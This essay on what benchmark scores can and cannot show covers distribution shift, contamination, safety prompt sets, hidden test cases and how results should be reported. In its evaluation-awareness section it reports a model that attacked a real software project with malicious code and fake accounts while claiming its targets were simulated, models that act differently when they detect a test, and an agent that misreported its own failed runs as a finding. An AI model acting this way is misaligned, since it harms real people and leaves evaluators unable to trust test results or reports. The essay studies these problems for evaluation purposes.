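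P_test is unclear too. People write test questions or pick them from exams, and they often keep only the ones that current models get wrong. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long engineering tasks built this way. Roughly 400 candidate tasks passed automated checks, and the builders accepted 26, after rejecting tasks on which a leading model already scored too well. The usual margin of error for a held-out test assumes independent draws from P_test. For hand-picked tasks, that margin can only apply to a hypothetical pool of tasks that the same people might have accepted under the same rules, which is different from the tasks people use models for.

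The deployment distribution, P_deploy, differs between users. It also changes as models improve, because people give them tasks they wouldn't have tried to delegate a year earlier.

### What "same distribution" could mean

The clearest way to define real use is to name a product and a period, such as every request that one company's support assistant received in October. That is a finite list, so the company can sample from it at random and get test examples from exactly that distribution. The test result applies to that assistant but is little evidence of how well a coding tool built on the same model would perform.

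Another option is to name a population of tasks, such as all paid work in an economy. Some benchmark builders choose domains by their share of economic output. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that this is a mistake because AI's effects are spread very unevenly and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their 206 tasks come from fields such as chip design, law and biology, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. A labour ministry and a chip designer could reasonably want different populations, and data would not settle which one is right.

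A more modest aim is to match one feature of the cases, such as difficulty, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They give many models the same questions and estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, assuming that the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability minus the difficulty. They then place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure the mismatch between a benchmark and the intended use as the average distance that questions would have to move along this scale to reproduce the intended mix of difficulties.

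Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and one model's lead over another grows steadily from zero on the easiest questions to 20 points on the hardest. The lead is 6 points on a benchmark with an average difficulty of 0.3, and 12 points on a user's questions if each is 0.3 harder. Sun and colleagues prove that the two leads can't differ by more than the mismatch times the steepest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. In this example, that limit is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. If the lead on the user's questions is larger than the limit, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

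Ten of the 25 benchmarks examined were at least 0.10 away from an even spread over the scale. An even spread is the safest target for someone who doesn't know where on the scale two models differ, but it doesn't describe any particular use. The theorem also assumes that a model does equally well on any two sets of questions with the same difficulty. This is a strong assumption, because a chemistry question and a contract-law question may be equally hard for models in general while a particular model can answer only one.

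### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants, appear in the training text. It is a separate problem from distribution shift. Even if a benchmark were a perfect random sample of what users ask, its score would be too high if the model had been trained on the answers, because the guarantee for a held-out test requires the model to be independent of the test cases.

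When developers gather training text from the web, they may collect a copy of a benchmark's files or teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also use similar questions in later training, or add the real ones on purpose to raise a score.

Memorising test answers raises a model's score only on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Suppose a model would get 70% of the questions right unaided, and has memorised the answers to a fraction c of them that are no harder or easier than the rest. Memorisation then adds at most 0.3c to its score, which is 3 percentage points if c is 10% and 15 if c is 50%.

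Finding c is the difficult part. When the training text is public, researchers can search it for the questions. Otherwise they need indirect signs. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tried three of these signs on six now-outdated models, using questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results together with the correct answer, which was true of 13.8%. Next, they had a model reword 100 questions, replacing key names with indirect descriptions, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Finally, they hid either a wrong answer or a word of the question and asked each model to restore it. On average, a model restored enough of the hidden text for 72.5% of the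 questions to be flagged.

For a model that would score 70% unaided, a share of 13.8% could add at most 4 points, whereas 72.5% could add 22. The choice of method therefore matters more than anything else in the study, and each method has a weakness:

- A page on the web may never have entered a model's training text, and the training text may contain pages that the search missed.
- An indirect description adds a step to the question, so accuracy could fall without any memorisation. The study's own tables also disagree about the fall, which is 7.0 points when averaged over models and 11.5 when averaged over subjects.
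- Reddy and Karmakar compare the restored words with random picks from a whole vocabulary, but the rest of a sentence often gives the missing word away.

One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never restored a hidden word exactly, and it scored only 29% on the original questions, where guessing would give about 25%. A fault in how the researchers read its answers could explain both results.

The web search is fair evidence that a noticeable share of MMLU was easy to find online, but it doesn't measure how many points the models gained as a result. Reddy and Karmakar put the gain at about 4 points, but they got this figure by multiplying accuracy, the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4.

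A benchmark's owner can avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private. According to Reddy and Karmakar, when researchers rebuilt MMLU with strict checks for contamination, scores fell and the ranking of the models changed.

### Safety prompts and ordinary chats

Developers also test whether models comply with harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections, contain 520 and 400 such requests. In July 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real conversations with chatbots.

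Kaur scored the similarity of pairs of prompts by the distinctive words they share and by the numerical representations that a neural network gives them. Pairs within the safety collections averaged 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, while pairs of a safety prompt and an ordinary query averaged 0.057 and 0.055. The two safety collections were also about as different from each other as they were from the ordinary queries, so they don't look like two samples from one source.

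This result is less damaging than it may appear, as Kaur also points out. Prompts on a single theme resemble one another more than they resemble general conversation, and the designers of a safety test want attacks rather than typical requests. Ordinary queries are also only part of what a deployed model receives, and the comparison does not measure how far the safety prompts are from real attacks. A safety collection could be far from ordinary use and still close to what attackers send. Checking this would take a large public record of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers such a record more urgent than bigger benchmarks.

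If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts drawn independently from a test distribution, its harm rate on that distribution is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This does not bound its harm rate in deployment without an assumption about how the distribution of deployment prompts relates to the test distribution.

Safety prompts aren't independent either. Benchmark developers often write them from templates, which produces families of paraphrases. If each family has 25 prompts and the correlation within it is 0.1, Kaur's formula makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Rare harms would be easy to miss even if the test prompts perfectly matched real use. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests has a 95% chance of giving none on 520 independent prompts.

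### Visible and hidden cases

OWE-Bench more directly measures the gap between scores on development cases and scores on hidden ones. It gives an AI agent, a model that can run programs and work through a long task by itself, between 4 and 18 hours to improve a piece of engineering, such as a database engine or an aircraft design. The agent receives some cases to develop against. Cole and colleagues then grade the finished work on both these cases and hidden ones, using the same scoring rule where possible.

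Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. On the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, scores were 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. The three strongest models averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast their scores on the hidden cases, all fourteen overestimated them, by 21 points on average.

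The average gap combines two sources. On nine tasks, the builders drew the visible and hidden cases in the same way, so a shift in distribution can't explain the gap there, which still averaged 10.6 points. The agents had revised their work against the visible cases, so the work was no longer independent of them, just as an analyst's model stops being independent of a held-out set that the analyst keeps reusing. The size of the effect varied widely. It was at most 3.1 points on five of the nine tasks, so the other four must have averaged about 20.

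On tasks where the hidden cases differed by design, visible scores exceeded hidden scores by an average of 23.8 points, but most of this gap came from two tasks. One required a method for detecting faulty bearings that would work on new machines, and the other required a way to fill gaps in satellite images of new regions. Visible scores on these two were 67 to 70 points too high, while the models had predicted a loss of only 15 to 18 points. Without these two tasks, the group's average gap falls to 9.0 points, slightly below the average for tasks with no shift. Knowing that a shift had occurred would therefore have been a poor guide to how much a solution's score would fall.

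One computer-aided design task was to write a program that rebuilds a mechanical part from a drawing. The best attempt by Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, rebuilt two example parts perfectly. On two hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1, because it missed details that the examples didn't contain.

Cole and colleagues call the difference the "deployment gap", although the hidden cases are part of the benchmark and nobody used the work in practice. The 18-point figure probably also overstates the gap on ordinary engineering tasks. The builders rejected tasks on which leading models did well. This favoured tasks with low hidden scores, which tend to have larger gaps. Cole and colleagues warn that their results describe this selected set of tasks rather than typical engineering work.

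### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its staff have also tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They grade each result against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

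*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166. A month later, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The two again roughly tied on the index, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score as 174. But on Epoch's own tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six models in the study met the standard for an employee.

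Models that nearly tied on the index scored equally at work in October but very differently in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored several points higher on the index than its predecessor but did no better on Epoch's tasks.

Such differences arise partly because an overall score is an average, and two models can reach the same average in different ways. Suppose one model gets 90% on mathematics and 70% on software, while another gets 80% on both. With equal weights, they tie at 80%. For a user whose work is nine-tenths software and one-tenth mathematics, the first scores 72% and the second still scores 80%. The October models differed in this way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

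Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and another employer might see a smaller difference between the models or the opposite order. The staff also remove tasks that models have mastered, so the averages understate how much of Epoch's work a model can do. For example, they dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

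The scoring rule can produce a gap even when the tasks are the same. Hong and colleagues point out that all the work behind the 65% would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. As a rough illustration, a model that meets each of a project's 20 requirements with 90% probability, independently, will satisfy 90% of the requirements on average but complete only about 12% of projects without a fault.

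The Remote Labor Index uses the stricter kind of score. Human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. That is about a sixfold increase, though both scores are low for models that do very well on most exams.

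A benchmark can also measure something other than what users need. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which good test results didn't lead to useful systems. In one, coding models passed tests of whether their programs worked, but nearly 40% of the programs had security flaws. Many of the cases involve older systems, and because the collection includes only failures, it can't show how common such failures are.

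### What benchmark scores do predict

A language model's scores on a few benchmarks help predict its scores on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers for each model, combined with weights for each benchmark, explain more than 90% of the variation among models. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. When they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using five known scores for each and otherwise only data from before its release, the median error was 4.83 points.

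This method would not work if each benchmark measured only its own quirks. The most likely explanation for its success is that the benchmarks depend on some of the same general abilities. But developers also tune their models for many of the same benchmarks, and contamination may affect several at once, which would produce correlations too. An error of about 4 points is small compared with the range across 84 models, but it is too large to separate models with similar scores. On OWE-Bench, for example, the models in second, third and fourth place were within 3.0 points of one another. The method predicts scores on other benchmarks rather than success in real use.

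Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts the outcome that matters. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking agents by how well their order on a benchmark predicts their order under new conditions. They measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

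Patel and colleagues' main evidence is a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. For planning, the rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 among 20 teams, though hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams. With so few teams, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, so the second result is weak evidence either way. Patel and colleagues call it only suggestive, but count it as partial support for their view that rankings transfer poorly. They cite the rebuilt ImageNet as another case of rankings failing to transfer, although the order of the models changed little there.

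On OWE-Bench, by contrast, the rank correlation between visible and hidden scores was 0.96 across the fourteen models. Part of the difference may be due to how widely the competitors' scores varied. The OWE-Bench models' overall scores ranged from 1% to 55%, and such large gaps make a ranking hard to change. In the planning contest, the 20 teams shared only eight different public scores.

Even with a correlation of 0.96 between visible and hidden scores, an individual model's rank can be badly wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's visible scores were 35 points above its hidden ones, and ranking by visible scores would have moved it from eighth to fifth. Visible scores were less useful for picking the best of one model's eight attempts than for ranking models. Choosing by visible score achieved 71% of the possible improvement in physical engineering but only 34% in software, where one attempt in seven passed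 every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. Across the 21 tasks, the more visible scores overstated hidden scores, the less useful they were for choosing between attempts.

### Models that can recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model treats a case the same way wherever it comes from. A model that can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may not. This changes which distribution shifts matter. A date stamp found only on deployment photographs does no harm to a classifier that ignores it. But if a model's behaviour depends on whether it appears to be in a test, any detail that separates tests from real use can affect that behaviour.

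Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 90% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests, it will misbehave in 1% of test cases and 9% of real ones. If the model could not distinguish tests from real cases, the two rates would be equal.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reported,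 the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its publicly released models, so the rate doesn't directly apply to ordinary use.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation to find out why the model did this. In its written reasoning, the model often claimed, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less marked.

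The evidence that the model attacked because it took the targets for simulations is weak. AISI found that the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model's references to a simulation may have been closer to an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

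Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Test results alone can't settle this, because a 5% attack rate could come from a model that attacks in 5% of all cases, or from one that attacks in half of the cases it treats as real but treats 90% of test cases as tests and doesn't attack in those. More cases of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise without favouring either explanation. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, all the tests together can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does.

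Random samples of live use avoid this difficulty because their cases are real. But if a harm occurs once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

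## Benchmark results as conditional claims

Suppose a developer announces that a model scores 95% on benchmark B, answering 1,900 of its 2,000 questions correctly. People can interpret this announcement in at least three ways, and each interpretation needs different evidence.

### Three readings of one score

The narrowest reading of a benchmark result is a **test report**, such as "the model answered 1,900 of these 2,000 questions correctly." To support it, the developer needs the questions, the answer key, the model's answers, and a record of the model's version and settings. Anyone with access to these can repeat the count. The report can be true even if the model memorised the answers or no user will ever ask such questions.

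The **conditional claim** is that if the cases that arise in use come from the same distribution as the test questions, the model will answer roughly 95% of them correctly. As with any held-out score, the evidence is that the test had enough questions, drawn independently from one source, and that the model had not learned from any of them. With 2,000 questions, the margin of error is 3.0 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the forecast is 92% to 98%. A developer can defend this claim without knowing anything about the users, because all the evidence concerns the test.

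The **deployment claim** is that the model will be right about 95% of the cases it handles in use, with no condition attached. A developer who infers this from the benchmark needs all the evidence for the conditional claim, plus evidence that users' cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Alternatively, the developer can label a random sample of live cases, which supports the deployment claim directly for the period sampled, without the benchmark.

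The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws part of this distinction in guidance from February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across a broader population of similar questions. Test reports give benchmark accuracy, whereas the conditional claim estimates generalized accuracy. Neither measures accuracy in deployment unless users' questions belong to that population. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the guidance, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance.

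Different findings would refute each claim. A recount could refute the test report. A score of only 80% on a large new set of questions from the same source would refute the conditional claim. A score of 80% in a month of live use would refute the deployment claim, but the test report and the conditional claim could still be true.

### Stated and unstated assumptions

The PAC guarantee is also a conditional claim. The definition of PAC learnability requires the examples to come from the same distribution D that defines the error, so the assumption that the data contain no spurious correlations (patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere) is explicit. If D won't stay fixed in some application, that is a reason not to apply the theorem there, but the proof is still valid.

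The complaint also slightly misdescribes the assumption, which requires only that the patterns in the data persist when the model is used. A spurious correlation that persists does not weaken the guarantee. For example, the X-ray network that learned to recognise hospitals ranked new patients well when they came from the same two hospitals in the same proportions.

The complaint is fairer when it is about summaries of the theorem. For example, let H contain every computer program of at most 10,000 bits that answers yes or no. By the formula for finite sets of rules, about 694,000 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, provided one of the programs is perfect. It is tempting to conclude that a machine can learn any yes-or-no task a short program can do from fewer than a million examples. That summary leaves out the condition that the examples come from the distribution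 on which the program will be used. (It also ignores the time needed to search through the programs.)

Any guarantee about accuracy is a theorem that depends on premises, and stating those premises gives users something to check. A method without a guarantee does not necessarily make fewer assumptions than a method with one. It may lack a guarantee only because nobody has found conditions under which it works, and there may be no such conditions.

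Some guarantees make no assumption about how the data arise, and Wasserman describes one. A learner sees cases one at a time and has N rules that each predict the label. It forecasts a number between 0 and 1 by averaging the rules' predictions, giving more weight to rules that have predicted better so far, and then learns the true label, which is 0 or 1. Its loss on each case is the distance between the forecast and the label. For any sequence of n cases, even one an adversary chose, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best single rule by at most √(ln N/(2n)).

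With 16 rules and 1,000 papayas, the learner's average loss is guaranteed to be at most 3.7 percentage points above that of the best rule, even if the season changes. But if the best rule was wrong on 40% of the papayas, the learner's average loss could be 43.7%. The learner also has to taste every papaya after making its forecast. People want a benchmark score to predict a model's absolute accuracy on unlabelled cases, which requires an assumption about those cases.

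### From a score to an inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework covers a wider range of inferences than the step from test to deployment. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it from the work of Michael Kane, who studied educational tests and held that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. They write the general form as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. A researcher first defines the inference and specifies conditions that would make it valid. The researcher then collects evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

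They break large inferences into smaller ones, each with its own conditions. These are the four that matter most for the use of a model:

| Inference | What someone concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would score about the same on more cases from the benchmark's source | The test cases are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and distributions, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
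| Conceptualization | The score holds for a whole task, such as image classification | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, its data represent the task's classes, and its metric reflects success |
| Decision | People should act on the score according to some rule | The rule reflects the costs and benefits, is fair across subgroups, and has no harmful systemic effects |

ImageNet meets the conditions to different degrees. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider generalization well supported for ImageNet, apart from concern about reuse of the test set. Extrapolation fails for absolute accuracy, which dropped on rebuilt and alternative datasets, but works fairly well for model rankings. The labels are a problem for conceptualization, because each picture has only one official label although about 20% have several plausible ones.

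Because a picture can have more than one reasonable label, the ImageNet competition let a model make five guesses and counted it right if any of them matched the given label. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" are counted as right. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is counted wrong, even if the picture shows a dog in a street and all five guesses are reasonable.

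An accurate score can still be a poor reason to act, so a decision needs separate support. The lender whose applicants all switched to Oxfords would fail the condition about systemic effects, no matter how well its model predicted repayment before the switch.

Their other case study is an example of narrowing an inference. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict American teenagers' life outcomes at age 15 from surveys of their families since birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Some researchers asked whether these scores showed that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

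Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the poor predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge do not show that life outcomes are unpredictable, because that inference also requires enough data and the right measurements. The dataset had 12,942 features but only 4,242 families. Later interviews with 40 of the children and their families also revealed causes that the surveys had not recorded, such as one child's strong support from people outside the immediate family. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that predictions of this sort, from the data typically available, will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

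In this framework, a deployment claim is a generalization followed by an extrapolation to a particular distribution. A hospital can skip conceptualization because it only needs to know whether a model works on its own patients, not whether the model is good at "diagnosis" in general. If the hospital must also decide whether to act on the model's alerts, the framework's conditions for decisions apply.

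One weakness of the framework is that its main condition for extrapolation, that performance is stable across all relevant distributions, nearly restates the conclusion that the score carries over to each of them. The framework therefore can't supply the missing evidence for a deployment claim. It is more useful as a guide to where to look for that evidence. For example, testing a model at six hospitals gives a developer some evidence about a seventh, while testing it at only one gives very little.

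### If the distributions are never exactly the same

A critic could argue that the conditional reading makes benchmark scores hard to refute but also useless. Two real distributions are almost never identical. If the condition is always false, the claim gives no information about any real case, whether the score is 50% or 95%.

The premise is true of most uses. An exception is a random sample from a finished archive, which matches the archive by design. The objection would succeed if the conditional claim covered only identical distributions.

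The total variation bound allows a graded version of the claim that applies to every deployment distribution. For the model that scored 95% on 2,000 questions, the error in use is at most the 5% observed on the test, plus 3 points for chance, plus the distance between the test and deployment distributions. The error is therefore at most 10% at a distance of 0.02 and at most 18% at a distance of 0.10. Every deployment distribution is at some distance from the test distribution, so this version does not assume that the two are the same. It also distinguishes a score of 95% from one of 50%, for which the bound at a distance of 0.10 would be 63%.

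This answers the charge that the claim is empty, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. A distance like that between the large image datasets, at least about 0.54, would put this model's limit at 62% or more. The developer also usually doesn't know the distance.

A more specific condition can give a better forecast. Suppose that 80% of benchmark B's questions are about short documents, where the model gets 98%, and 20% are about long ones, where it gets 83%, for an overall accuracy of 95%. A law firm finds that 70% of its documents are long. If the model's accuracy on each kind of document carries over, its accuracy at the firm will be 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 83% = 87.5%. The two distributions are at least 0.5 apart, so the general bound would have been nearly useless here. Instead of assuming that the distributions are the same, the firm assumes that the model's accuracy on short and long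 documents carries over. This assumption could also be wrong, but the firm can check it more easily, using a few dozen labelled documents of each kind.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe validity as gradual, but they mean that evidence can support the conditions of an inference more or less strongly. In the total variation version, the claim itself gets weaker as the distance grows, even if the distance is certain. A developer needs to track both how different the deployment cases might be and how good the evidence for that estimate is.

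### Whether failures can still count against the claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the i.i.d. assumption "not directly testable". This raises a second worry, that an assumption nobody can verify might protect a claim from refutation. When a model fails in use, its developer can say that the distribution must have shifted and that the benchmark result was right.

The developer may be correct about the benchmark result, but the claim about deployment still fails. If the score and the assumptions together imply good performance, and performance is bad, then the score or at least one assumption is wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the conditions to the spans of a bridge between a score and a conclusion, where one failed span can invalidate the inference. By blaming a shift, the developer admits that the assumption of matching distributions was false for this use, so the score was not a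 good reason to expect the model to work there.

Suppose the developer forecast an error rate of at most 8% in use, but the model's owner labels 200 random live cases and finds 30 mistakes, or 15%. If the true error rate were 8% or less, the probability of 30 or more mistakes would be below 1%. The two main explanations are that the live cases differ from the test cases, or that the test score was too high from the start, perhaps because the training text contained the test questions.

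The developer can distinguish a distribution shift from a fault in the original test by testing the model on fresh questions from the benchmark's original source. An error near 5% would point to a shift, and one near 15% to a fault in the test. This check is harder than it sounds, as the attempt to rebuild ImageNet showed, but it means that the conditional claim can also be refuted.

A model's past failures are also evidence about its next use. After several poor results from Epic's first sepsis model, another hospital has little reason to assume that its patients will match the ones in Epic's original data, even if some peculiarity of the hospital or study involved could explain each result.

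### What happens to the condition in practice

Even if the conditional reading is right, people may not use it, since benchmark scores are easy to repeat without their conditions. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) gives a detailed example.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to people who write marketing material and other plain-language text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint, the company had not built or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic text.

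The students had also published results for the model on non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC compares the model to a coin toss, which is fair only for AI-written text. If the mixture was half and half and both figures come from the same test, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human texts. Still, the advertised accuracy was far above anything the students had measured on the kind of text most customers submitted. The students' results showed how much accuracy depended on the kind of text, but the company's advertisements left out that condition.

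One enforcement case can't show how common this is. Several reviews have examined how researchers word their own results, mostly in medicine and in work on language models:

- Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, reviewed 62 studies of cancer prediction models from 2019. In 56% of them, the authors used overly strong or leading words about their work. Only 14 of the 62 included an external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the data used to develop it.
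- Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2024), in *SPIN-PM*, named one form of the problem "misleading transportability", which means unjustified claims that a model will work in routine care or in other populations. In one of their examples, the authors of a study that only developed a model recommended it for predicting fatty liver disease in practice. They define the fault but don't count how often it occurs.
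- Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested.
- Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined claims that a model is the "state of the art" on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one property that readers would assume was missing, such as a meaningful lead or a lead on most of the tasks.

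These reviews are good evidence that authors often claim more than they have shown, but the reviews measure different things. Using strong words is different from dropping a condition. An abstract about "AI" extends a result from the models tested to other models, whereas a deployment claim extends it to other cases, and a paper can do one without the other. Gringras and Salahshoor also point out that a missing qualifier can make AI look worse than it is. In their invented example, a study finds that a small, cheap model fails at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it.

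Sometimes even the conditional claim has little support. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies that applied AI to kidney disease, found no clearly identifiable independent held-out set or external validation in 136 of them. Readers of those studies lack the usual evidence that the model would work on new patients from the same source, so the same-distribution assumption is a secondary concern.

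These reviews don't show whether researchers usually read benchmark scores conditionally and only advertisers and journalists forget the condition, because they all examined what authors wrote rather than what readers understood. Settling the question would require showing readers a benchmark result, asking what accuracy they would expect in a particular use, and seeing whether their answer changes when the test data clearly don't match that use.

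Users may overlook the conditions of a theorem too, because writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that they will check it. Wasserman writes that practitioners get "a false sense of security" from methods that a theorist has proved to work, because they lack the time or background to notice that the assumptions are implausible. Wasserman offers this as an opinion and gives no survey.

### Who should support the condition

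A benchmark's creators know where its cases came from, and the people who deploy a model know, or can find out, what cases it will meet. Supporting the condition requires comparing the two distributions, which neither group can do alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that most researchers use benchmarks they didn't create, so they don't control many of the conditions their inferences depend on. They ask benchmark creators to explain their design choices and stay in contact with users.

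Psychological testing has, over decades, developed a similar division of responsibility between a test's publisher and its users. According to a history of the field from EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, an early handbook of standards made both responsible for validation and required users to validate a test for their own purpose. Later standards, as summarised by Buros, a centre that reviews commercial tests, require the publisher to state and justify the recommended uses and to describe the population the test is for. A school that uses the test for another purpose has to find its own evidence that the test is valid for that purpose.

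The same division would work for benchmarks. The benchmark's authors would have to give readers a good description of the test distribution and evidence for the conditional claim. Those who deploy a model would have to show that their cases are close enough to the test distribution. In addition, sellers and anyone else who claims a figure for a particular use should have evidence for that use, since customers can't be expected to discover the condition themselves.

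US regulators already apply this rule to Workado. The FTC announced a final order that bars the company from claiming that a detector is effective unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), which explains the proposed order, adds that the company must describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order binds only Workado, but other sellers could adopt the practice at little expense.

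Many deployers can't measure a model's accuracy on their own cases. A small clinic may see too few cases of a disease to do so, and may have nobody to label them. Clinics with similar patients could pool their cases, or the seller could pay for local tests. If nobody does either, the model's accuracy at that clinic is unknown.

### What a paper could report

Authors can make the comparison much easier for deployers, most usefully by reporting how they found and selected the test cases, including the period, the place and any rule for rejecting cases. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks. To show why selection matters, they use the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a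 model's score wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers.

Authors should also give the margin of error, based on the number of independent cases. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Reporting scores for separate groups of cases takes almost no extra work and would let a reader like the law firm recalculate the average for its own mix of cases. A score on data from a second, deliberately different source would give readers a first idea of how much performance varies. In the same review, 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

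A paper also needs to state exactly what the authors tested. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined gave the date of the evaluation. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% stated whether that feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details.

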